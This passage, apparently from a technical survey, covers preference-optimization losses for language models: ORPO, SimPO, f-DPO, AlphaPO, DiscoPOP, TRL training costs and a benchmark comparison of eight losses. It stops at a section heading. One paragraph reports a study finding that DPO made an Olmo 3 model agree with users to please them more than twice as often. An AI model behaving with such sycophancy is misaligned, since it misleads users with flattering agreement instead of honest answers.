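ORPO combines preference training with SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small OPT model on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and found that the rejected responses became more likely too. The SFT loss teaches the model the general style of the dialogues, which both kinds of response share, and has no term that lowers the probability of the rejected ones. ORPO adds such a term:

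$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\bar p(y_w)}{1 - \bar p(y_w)} - \log \frac{\bar p(y_l)}{1 - \bar p(y_l)}\right), \qquad \bar p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the constant λ weights the preference term. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) credits ORPO with the idea of using average log-probability as a reward, although RRHF, a ranking method from 2023, had already used it. *RainbowPO* (2024) compares ORPO to CPO, which also has no reference model and adds an SFT term to a DPO-style loss on summed log-probabilities.

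In the worked pair, $\bar p$ is 0.116 for the chosen response and 0.216 for the rejected one. With λ = 0.1, which Hong and colleagues used for a Mistral model, the SFT term contributes 2.15 to the loss and the preference term 0.11. Almost all of the loss value therefore comes from imitating the chosen response.

The odds differ noticeably from the probabilities only because ORPO averages over tokens. Without averaging, the chosen response has a probability of $e^{-43}$, so 1 minus that probability is practically 1, and the log-odds would be practically equal to the log-probability.

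Hong and colleagues chose odds because a plain probability ratio would suppress rejected responses too strongly while the model is still learning the task. Suppose the chosen response has a per-token probability of 0.5 and training must open a gap of 2 between the scores. The rejected response's per-token probability then has to fall to 0.12 with log-odds, but to 0.07 with log-probabilities.

The odds amplify the gradient of likely responses, not unlikely ones as the ORPO paper claims, because the factor in its formula, $1/(1 - \bar p)$, grows as a response becomes more likely. In the worked pair, this factor is 1.13 for the chosen response and 1.28 for the rejected one.

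Without a reference model, ORPO keeps one model in memory and needs two forward passes per pair instead of four. It also removes the separate SFT stage, but this may reduce quality, since Meng and colleagues got better results when they started ORPO from an SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues also moved SFT into its own stage for their comparison of methods, and multiplied the log-odds by a constant β. They argued that the SFT term might be redundant because expanding the preference term already produces $-\log \bar p(y_w)$. However, the other terms in that expansion can cancel it, since the preference term depends only on the ratio of the two odds and does not change if both fall by the same factor.

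Gorbatovski and colleagues also point out that the odds score, unlike the log-ratio, is not derived from a reinforcement learning objective. ORPO keeps the Bradley-Terry form but is not derived from a formula for an optimal policy.

### SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model

SimPO has a partial derivation. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the average of $-\log \pi$ over the policy's own responses. With α as the weight of the bonus, the optimal policy and its inversion are

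$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)}, \qquad r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

The partition term cancels within a pair, as in DPO. The entropy bonus also explains why one can read SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model. If the reference model gives every response in a finite set the same probability, the KL divergence from it is a constant minus the policy's entropy, so penalizing the divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

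This derivation gives the summed log-probability as the score, which CPO uses. Çağatan and Akgün describe SimPO's length normalization and target margin as practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. Dividing α by each response's length generally prevents the partition terms from cancelling, because they become $\alpha \log Z(x)/|y_w|$ and $\alpha \log Z(x)/|y_l|$, which are equal only if the lengths are equal or Z(x) is 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that length-normalized probabilities also no longer form a true probability distribution.

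The uniform reading does not explain γ either. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem in which γ equals $\beta(\log U(y_w \mid x) - \log U(y_l \mid x))$ for a uniform distribution U. If U is uniform over whole responses, this difference is zero. If U is uniform over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens at each position, every token adds −10.8 to log U, so the difference depends on the lengths of the two responses. Dividing each log-probability by the length of its response makes the difference zero again.

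A positive γ corresponds to a reference model that favours the chosen response in every pair, which would require knowing the labels. Wu and colleagues reply that the chosen response had a higher score when the pair was selected, but a distribution that reflects those scores is not uniform. DPO's offset is β times the reference model's gap, so it varies from pair to pair and can be negative. In the worked pair it is 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2.

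Wu and colleagues' method, α-DPO, lets the target vary between pairs. It starts from an implicit reference model proportional to $U \cdot (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\alpha$, a form they say they set heuristically, and arrives at the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha\text{-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma - \alpha M^*\right)$$

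$M^*$ is the DPO margin βρ, standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the dataset. With γ = 1 and α = 0.2, a pair whose margin is one standard deviation above the mean has a target of 1.2. Pairs that the policy has already separated well therefore get a higher target, whereas DPO gives them less weight. The target is held constant when computing the gradient, so $M^*$ changes the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction. Computing $M^*$ requires the reference model again.

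α-DPO is the same as SimPO at α = 0. Wu and colleagues associate α = 1 with DPO, but substituting their implicit reference model into the DPO loss at α = 1 cancels the policy and leaves only the log-probabilities of the original reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To recover DPO, the implicit reference model would have to equal $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus also removes the pull back towards the starting model. As the policy drifts, the KL penalty grows, while the entropy bonus increases the reward for responses that have become unlikely under the policy. Çağatan and Akgün compared the two in online reinforcement learning, with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summarization. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with the KL penalty worked well, every model with the entropy bonus began to exploit the reward model's errors.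 At lower rates the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the smallest did about as well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT baseline. They ran each configuration once, on one task, so the odd result for the middle size may be due to chance.

SimPO has less of this risk because it trains on a fixed set of responses. Meng and colleagues found that the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small, which they attribute to low learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models. They acknowledge that, in principle, a SimPO model could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

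### f-DPO: other divergences

f-DPO keeps the reference model and changes the penalty. The KL divergence in RLHF is commonly called reverse KL; forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. Both are f-divergences, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, put into the RLHF objective in their general form:

$$D_f(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[f\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

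Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, not the loss function f in GPO. The optimal policy must have probabilities that add up to 1 and are never negative. Under these two constraints, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) + \lambda(x) - \mu(x,y)$$

The term λ(x) comes from the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels, as β log Z(x) does in DPO. The term μ(x, y) comes from the requirement that probabilities not be negative. It can differ between responses, but it is zero for every response to which the optimal policy gives positive probability. If f′ falls to minus infinity as π/π_ref approaches zero, the optimal policy gives every response positive probability, so μ is always zero and the score is β f′(π/π_ref).

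For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, which gives DPO's log-ratio plus a constant. The table shows four divergences applied to the pair from the worked example, where the ratio u is $e^{-1}$ for the chosen response and $e^{-6}$ for the rejected one.

| Divergence | f′(u) | Difference in f′ | Weight on the pair at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log u + 1 | 5.0 | 0.38 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 4.7 | 0.38 |
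| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2(1 − 1/√u) | 36.9 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 400.7 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Forward KL penalizes making a response rare so steeply that the current policy could be optimal only if the reward difference were very large. The loss on the pair is therefore already close to zero, and training stops lowering the probability of the rejected response.

This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, who trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Reverse KL had the highest accuracy, 67.2%, and the least varied responses. Forward KL had the most varied responses and an accuracy of 54.3%. Jensen-Shannon reached 66.8% with slightly more variety than reverse KL. They used the original DPO training configuration throughout, so some of the gap may arise because the same β has a different effect under each divergence.

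The total variation and chi-squared divergences do not meet the theorem's conditions. The slope of total variation takes only two values, so it does not determine the ratio. The slope of chi-squared, 2(u − 1), is still finite at zero, so the optimal policy may give some responses zero probability, and μ need not disappear. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) nevertheless lists later work that uses chi-squared regularization to limit over-optimization. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce one such method's results.

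### AlphaPO: reshaping SimPO's score

AlphaPO, which is separate from α-DPO, takes the slope of the α-divergence, $(1 - u^{-\alpha})/\alpha$, and replaces the ratio u with the per-token probability:

$$r_\alpha(x,y) = \beta\, \frac{1 - \bar p(y)^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As α approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's score. Every value of α ranks responses in the same order as SimPO, but α changes how strongly training pushes on each response. A small rise in a response's average log-probability raises its score by $\beta \bar p^{-\alpha}$ times that amount. When α is positive, this factor is larger for whichever response is less likely per token. In the worked pair that is the chosen response, whose factor is 1.85 times the rejected one's at α = 1. This helps to counter likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability during training. Once the chosen response becomes the more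 likely one, the rejected response has the larger factor.

Gupta and colleagues found that a slightly positive α worked best, raising the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 42.1% with SimPO to 45.4%. Wang and colleagues had found no such benefit from α-divergences in f-DPO, a difference that Gupta and colleagues attribute to length normalization.

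They also see an advantage in AlphaPO allowing any α, while f-DPO restricts α to values between 0 and 1. f-DPO needs that restriction to make the unknown terms in its derivation disappear. AlphaPO has no such terms because it doesn't derive its score from an objective.

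## What an experiment costs: the TRL trainer and the DiscoPOP search

Most of the losses in the previous sections need only four numbers per preference pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy, and of the same two under the reference model. For the worked pair, these are −43, −46, −42 and −40. DPO, IPO and SLiC combine them into the single difference ρ, while NCA and Cal-DPO use the two log-ratios separately. SimPO and ORPO also use the response lengths but no reference model, and KTO needs extra log-probabilities for its reference point.

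Computing the log-probabilities and their gradients takes nearly all the time in a training run. The loss adds a few arithmetic operations per pair, so replacing one loss with another hardly changes how long a run takes.

### Fifteen losses in one program

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, maintains TRL, a library of programs for training language models. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for its DPO program, listed 15 values of a setting called `loss_type`. The following code trains one model on one dataset with three of them:

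```python
from datasets import load_dataset
from trl import DPOConfig, DPOTrainer

pairs = load_dataset("trl-lib/ultrafeedback_binarized", split="train")

for loss in ["sigmoid", "hinge", "ipo"]:   # DPO, SLiC, IPO
    args = DPOConfig(output_dir=f"run-{loss}", loss_type=[loss], beta=0.1)
    DPOTrainer(model="Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B", args=args, train_dataset=pairs).train()
```

Each run starts from a fresh copy of the same small Qwen3 model, which is also the reference model because the code doesn't specify another. During training, the program logs the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the average margin, and the share of pairs with a positive margin. These quantities are defined the same way for every loss, so a developer can compare them across the three runs, unlike the loss values, which are on different scales.

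The other values of `loss_type` include NCA, BCO and both forms of APO. The `robust` loss corrects for an assumed share of flipped labels. The `aot` loss sorts the values in a batch and compares the chosen and rejected responses as two distributions, so it works better with large batches. A separate setting, which works with eight of the 15 losses, selects the divergence for f-DPO.

Developers can also mix losses. With `loss_type=["sigmoid", "bco_pair", "sft"]` and `loss_weights=[0.8, 0.2, 1.0]`, the TRL trainer runs mixed preference optimization, a method for models that process images as well as text.

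The code above uses a `beta` of 0.1 for all three losses, so a fair comparison would also need to adjust β for each one (see the section on IPO and SLiC).

### The cost of a sweep

By a common rule of thumb, processing existing text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and computing the gradients takes 4 more. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 60,000 preference pairs of 800 tokens each, or 48 million tokens. One pass over the data takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4.8 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations for the policy. The reference model needs no gradients, so it takes a third as many, about 0.8 × 10¹⁸.

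In standard DPO the reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Per parameter and token, a run takes 6 units of compute for the policy and 2 for the reference model. Ten runs with different losses or settings take 80 units without storage and 10 × 6 + 2 = 62 with it, a saving of 22.5%. The saving stays below 25% however many runs there are, because the reference model uses only 2 of the 8 units in each run.

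The memory saving can matter more. The stored values are two numbers per pair, or about half a megabyte for 60,000 pairs. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter reference model takes up 16 gigabytes, and a 70-billion-parameter one 140 gigabytes.

Stored values become obsolete when the reference model changes. TRL has an option, taken from TR-DPO, that updates the reference model every 512 steps by mixing 60% of the current policy with 40% of the old reference model, and it can't be used with stored values. Developers who generate new responses during training can't store values in advance either, because the responses don't exist yet. In the BPO experiments described earlier, fresh responses and an updated reference model gave the best results, so a developer may have to choose between better results and the computation saved by storing values.

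### DPO and PPO in Tülu 3

*Tulu 3* (2024) gives running times for a set of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The final DPO run for the 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs for 271,409 pairs, or about 18 GPU-hours per 60,000 pairs. The operation count above would take one H100 about two hours at 40% of its peak speed, so it is best read as a lower bound. The Tülu 3 responses may have been longer, and padding, communication between GPUs and memory-saving techniques that repeat some computations all add time.

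The developers also ran PPO on the prompts from one of their DPO datasets, with a reward model trained on the same preferences. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (servers with several GPUs each), while DPO took about 4 hours on one, or about a fourteenth of the node-hours. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's, but the developers had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought more effort might raise PPO's score. They used DPO for most of their preference experiments because each PPO run took so much more compute.

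Tülu 3 kept PPO for a final training stage on tasks where a program can check the answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this stage ran for 65 hours on eight GPUs. It raised the average benchmark score from 64.4 to 64.8 and the score on GSM8K's math problems from 84.3 to 87.6.

For the DPO stage, the developers chose a version called `sigmoid_norm` in TRL, which divides each log-ratio by the response length. It corresponds to the "log-ratio per token" score in the section on SimPO. They picked it after testing several methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model.

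| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model before preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8–52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5–55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8–57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO improved on the SFT model, but it also had the most attempts. Its scores varied more than those of all the other methods together. With β = 5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, it scored 53.4 after three passes over the data and 57.3 after one. With β = 2 and three passes, it scored 46.8, the worst result in the test. If the developers had tried only that setting, they would probably have rejected the method they ended up using.

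### Retuning and new data

The best settings depend on the data as well as the loss. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best score on one mix of preference data. On another mix, lowering the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the score from 71.1 to 74.4. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a typical search for a single loss, covering four learning rates, two values of β and four dataset sizes, with separate tuning for each dataset.

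A new architecture can also require new settings. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, although the same recipe had not done this to an ordinary model. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks, because these mechanisms had been configured for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. After the developers switched them off, DPO improved the model's responses and preserved its reasoning ability.

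Preference data can cost more than the training. For most of the Tülu 3 pairs, the developers collected responses to a prompt from four models and had GPT-4o rate each response on four qualities, so one pair took 16 ratings. They used the highest-rated response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower ratings. New prompts helped more than extra pairs made from the same responses. With 64,000 prompts, 383,000 pairs gave about the same results as 64,000 pairs. The choice of judge mattered little, with average scores ranging from 56.6 to 57.3 across five judges.

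Including responses from the model about to be trained also improved results, but those responses are specific to that model, so *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate DPO datasets for two model sizes. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), developers kept only the prompts from existing preference data and scored new responses with a 235-billion-parameter judge. They later found that a 27-billion-parameter judge did at least as well on outside tests of preference judgement.

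Delta learning avoids the judge by pairing a strong model's response with a much weaker model's. It assumes that the gap in quality matters more than how good either response is. *Olmo 3* (2025) adopted it because imitating the strong responses no longer improved its model, while contrasting them with worse ones still did. The strong responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the weak ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

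This shortcut can have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users to please them more than twice as often after DPO as before. The rate was higher after training only on delta-learning pairs than after training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

### What later open recipes use

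Most of these recipes use DPO, despite the many alternatives in TRL. *Jais 2* (2026) uses it for Arabic-centred models because it needs no external reward model, and notes that Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 also used it. Olmo 3 uses DPO more to improve reasoning beyond what SFT could provide than to align the model with human values. The Apertus 1.5 recipe includes DPO on a fixed dataset, then online DPO, which trains on new responses, and then a self-distillation stage that teaches the model a written charter.

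Anchored preference optimization is the main exception. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), Hugging Face used APO-Zero for its SmolLM3 model and gained 15 to 20 percentage points over the SFT model on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. That comparison doesn't show that APO-Zero is better than DPO. *EngGPT2* (2026) also has an "APO stage", which it describes as following the DPO paradigm.

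### The DiscoPOP search

A language model can write a loss that is a short function of four numbers. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose about 100 losses and tested each by training a model with it. They called the loss they selected Discovered Preference Optimization, or DiscoPOP.

GPT-4's instructions included the code for DPO with its four inputs and the value of β, 0.05. GPT-4 had to propose a new function with the same inputs, name it and give a reason for it. The first message also included the code and scores of four existing losses. If a proposed function failed a simple test, such as returning one loss per pair, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.

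The researchers used each valid loss to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 7,000 preference pairs. They kept the learning rate, β and the other settings fixed. Each run took about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, so 100 runs took roughly 400 GPU-hours. The same search with PPO would have taken more than 5,000 GPU-hours, assuming the ratio of PPO to DPO compute recorded for Tülu 3. After each run, GPT-4 judged the model's answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, on a scale up to 10. The search program then gave GPT-4 the average score as feedback for its next proposal.

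In one published search log, DPO scored 7.89 and the hinge loss scored 7.88. GPT-4 added a margin to DPO (7.71), summed the logistic and hinge losses (7.74), gave the logistic part more weight (7.86), squared the logistic loss (7.60), and borrowed a weighting scheme from object detection (7.84). Its comments were sometimes wrong about the results. For example, it described the loss with a margin as better than the hinge loss, which had scored higher. Another proposal divided ρ by 2 before applying the DPO loss, which is the same as halving β in DPO, and scored 7.87.

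The log also gives an idea of how noisy the scores are. In the first proposal, GPT-4 subtracted a margin of 0.1 from ρ before multiplying by β, which changed βρ by only 0.005. The loss was practically identical to DPO's, yet it scored 0.18 lower. The best loss in the search beat DPO by only 0.09. A single MT-Bench score per loss is therefore too noisy to rank the top candidates.

### What the search found

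Lu and colleagues listed seven discovered losses that scored above DPO and tested them on tasks not used in the search. The table shows four of these losses. Hugging Face trained the published DPO model with the recipe that Lu and colleagues followed for DPO.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4 | Length-controlled | Reddit summaries, win rate against human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
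| DPO | 7.89 | 11.2% | 12.8% | 88.3% |
| DPO, published model | 7.81 | 12.0% | 14.7% | – |
| DBAQL | 7.98 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 84.7% |
| PADLL | 7.94 | 14.1% | 14.9% | 88.5% |
| AQFL | 7.93 | 13.6% | 15.6% | 85.0% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 13.2% | 14.8% | 87.6% |

DBAQL, which won the search, did worse than DPO on both new tasks. DiscoPOP had ranked sixth of the seven, but Lu and colleagues selected it because it did consistently well elsewhere and had unusual properties. On AlpacaEval, DiscoPOP's length-controlled win rate was two points higher than that of their own DPO model and almost the same as the published DPO model's. On summaries, it did slightly worse than DPO. In a third test, the IMDb film-review task from the original DPO experiments, it got a higher reward than DPO at a lower KL divergence when β was between 0.025 and 0.1.

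PADLL's results are at least as good, and its formula is simpler. It multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 for pairs with a positive ρ and by 0.45 for pairs with a negative ρ. Like FocalPO, it reduces the influence of badly ranked pairs.

DiscoPOP blends the logistic loss with the exponential loss:

$$f(\beta\rho) = \big(1 - \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\big)\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta\rho}\big) + \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\, e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

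The weight on each loss depends on the margin, and the two weights are equal at a margin of zero. The formula is close to the logistic loss for badly ranked pairs and close to the exponential loss for well-ranked pairs. The worked pair, with a margin of 0.5, has a DiscoPOP loss of 0.61, the same as its exponential loss.

DiscoPOP's exponential loss is larger than its logistic loss, so shifting weight towards it can raise the total even as both losses fall. This makes DiscoPOP non-convex. At β = 0.05, the loss rises from a local minimum at ρ = −2.37 to a local maximum at ρ = 1.44. (The paper labels these values as βρ, but they are values of ρ.) Training starts at ρ = 0, where the loss is rising, so the first step favours the rejected response. This violates the condition f′(0) < 0 that Tang and colleagues set for a sensible loss.

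Most pairs nonetheless end up well ranked. On the IMDb data, 92.4% finished above the local maximum, 6.2% below the local minimum, and 1.35% in between. Updates on other pairs presumably push a pair past the local maximum. Lu and colleagues found that the true rewards of the two responses differed by an average of 0.98 for the pairs in between, against 3.90 for the rest. They suggest that the local minimum may catch pairs with unreliable labels.

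The shape also makes DiscoPOP sensitive to β. The turning points are at fixed values of βρ, so at β = 0.01 the rising stretch runs from ρ = −11.9 to 7.2, and a pair must move a long way to get past it. In the IMDb test at this β, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. At β = 2.5 the stretch is very narrow and steep, and training collapsed after a spike in the loss. The search had used only β = 0.05, so candidates were never penalized for failing at other values. GPT-4's code for five of the seven losses, including DiscoPOP, did not scale ρ by β throughout, and Lu and colleagues had to rewrite the formulas.

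The DiscoPOP results also show why evaluation remains expensive. Of the four losses compared, DiscoPOP was the least accurate at ranking held-out pairs, but its MT-Bench score was higher than DPO's. Ranking accuracy takes almost no extra computation once the four log-probabilities are available, but here it was a poor guide to the quality of the model's writing. To measure that quality, researchers have to generate responses and pay a judge to read them.

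### Searches after DiscoPOP

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, avoided that expense by searching on simulated robots, where the true reward is known. They replaced the KL penalty with a Bregman divergence, a type of distance generated by a convex function called a mirror map. Repeating the DPO derivation gives the reward, up to a term that cancels within each pair, as

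$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \phi^{-1}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\big) - \beta\, \phi^{-1}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The increasing function φ⁻¹ comes from the mirror map. When φ⁻¹ is the logarithm, the formula gives DPO's log-ratio. Alfano and colleagues used small neural networks to represent φ⁻¹ and, in some searches, the loss as well. At each step they made 256 slightly different versions of the networks, trained a robot controller with each, and moved the networks' weights toward the versions whose controllers earned more reward. Training 256 language models per step would take too much compute.

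The main task was to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk without using one of its legs. With a reference model and a fixed logistic loss, the search found DPO again. When it could also change the loss, it found better objectives for this task. With 10% of the labels flipped, the best one earned a reward of 3,834, compared with 3,162 for IPO, the best existing method. Unlike DPO's loss, the discovered losses still had a large gradient after the chosen behaviour had become more likely than the rejected one.

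These losses did poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect that the losses had overfitted to the robot task, where the data covered most situations, and note that the search had shaped them only over a narrow range of log-probabilities. They then used the same findings to design a loss by hand, and it did better. It starts as SFT and gradually turns into SimPO. Its best version beat DPO's AlpacaEval win rate by 1.5 to 8.8 points in three settings, although DPO was ahead in one of them after controlling for length.

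More recent searches screen candidate losses before training with them. In *AutoPref*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write preference losses for routing and scheduling problems. Each candidate had to run without errors, give usable gradients and reverse the direction of its gradient when the two solutions in a pair were swapped. DiscoPOP would fail this last test for some values of ρ, because its loss rises over an interval. Candidates that passed went through short training runs from both an untrained and a partly trained model, to guard against losses that help only early in training. The search first chose a loss for single pairs and then a rule for weighting pairs against one another. The resulting objectives beat the best hand-designed ones on all four types of problem, but solution quality in these problems can be computed exactly, so evaluation is far less noisy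 than with a chat model.

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) applies the idea to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method outside the DPO family that compares several responses to the same prompt. Language-model agents produced 63 variants, and the best raised the overall score on mathematics benchmarks by 4.6 points, to 52.5. Answers to mathematics problems are easy to check, which again makes each evaluation more reliable.

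*EvoRank* (2026) reports that automated loss search failed on the task of ranking search results. The possible gains from a better loss were smaller than the noise in any evaluation fast enough to run during the search, and the discovered losses did not carry over to new tests. The DiscoPOP scores have a similar problem, since the score of a near-copy of DPO differed from DPO's by more than the score of any discovered loss did.

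## A comparison of eight losses under one protocol

The DiscoPOP search used the same β for every loss, although each loss has its own best value. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead tuned eight existing losses separately on the same data and models. They found that pairwise losses did better than pointwise ones on several models, and that the choice between log-ratio and log-odds scores made little difference.

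### The eight losses and how they were tuned

Four of the losses are pairwise (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four are pointwise (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), from 2024, is the pointwise counterpart of ORPO. It applies cross-entropy to the log-odds of each response's per-token probability $\bar p$ and adds an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log \bar p(y_w) - \lambda\big[\log \sigma(s_w) + \log \sigma(-s_l)\big], \qquad s = \log \frac{\bar p(y)}{1 - \bar p(y)}$$

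The logistic function inverts the log-odds, so the bracket equals $\log \bar p(y_w) + \log(1 - \bar p(y_l))$. ASFT's preference term therefore falls as the chosen response becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely, with no comparison between the two. For the worked pair it is 2.40, while ORPO's is 1.13. Gorbatovski and colleagues proved that ASFT's term is never smaller than ORPO's.

For both ASFT and ORPO, the researchers moved SFT into its own stage and added a β so that all eight methods had the same set-up.

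For the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 208,000 UltraChat dialogues, then trained them on 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, using a GPT model as the judge for both. They also trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to solve math problems whose answers a program could check.

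The researchers tested each loss with at least six values of β and, in most cases, four learning rates, then reported its best result. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best β ranged from 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO to 1.0 for SimPO.

On that model, the sweeps covered 36 combinations of β and learning rate for NCA, 18 for DPO and only 7 for SimPO, whose combinations all used the same learning rate. The best of many attempts tends to look better than the best of a few, which would favor NCA, so this imbalance probably did not cause the advantage of the pairwise losses.

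### The effect of separating SFT

The original one-stage version of ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With a separate SFT stage and no SFT term in the loss, it reached 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4% in the same experiment. ASFT improved less, from 14.5% to 16.4%.

ORPO scored only 13.4% when the researchers started from an SFT model but kept the SFT term, so the extra stage alone doesn't explain its gain. Continuing to imitate the chosen responses during preference training evidently lowered its score.

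Tuning β raised the AlpacaEval scores further, by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On the summarization task, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. ASFT would have looked almost useless for summarization if β had been left at its implied value of 1.

The SFT stage can be short. For all eight losses, SFT on 5–10% of the UltraChat dialogues gave at least 95% of the AlpacaEval score achieved with the full dataset.

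### Pairwise and pointwise results

The table shows the best result for each loss. The summarization figures are win rates against reference summaries, and the mathematics figures are averages over six sets of problems.

| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama 8B | ArenaHard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 35.6% | 10.3% | 2.6% | 24.0% |
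| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 28.2% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

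On summaries, seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons, which leaves little room for differences. In each of the other three columns, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. The same was true for the Mistral model on both chat benchmarks. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the pointwise Cal-DPO averaged 29.4% in mathematics, above the pairwise SimPO at 28.9%.

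The result held when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each loss's three best settings on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so it does not depend on one lucky setting per loss. The pairwise losses scored between 25.7% and 27.1% on AlpacaEval, and the pointwise losses scored between 20.3% and 22.8%.

The eight losses differ in many ways, so a cleaner test keeps the score fixed and changes only whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. ORPO (pairwise) and ASFT (pointwise) share a score, and ORPO was ahead by more than 7 points on both chat benchmarks. The researchers built two more pairs from the scores of AlphaPO and of f-DPO with forward KL. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, AlphaPO's score averaged 31.6% in a pairwise loss and 29.2% in a pointwise one, while the forward-KL score averaged 28.4% and 27.5%, respectively.

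Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the type of loss matters more than the score. The log-ratio and log-odds results fit that conclusion, but the forward-KL results do not. A pairwise loss with the forward-KL score did worse than all four pointwise losses in the table, so a poor choice of score can outweigh the advantage of comparing responses.

### What p = 0.014 means

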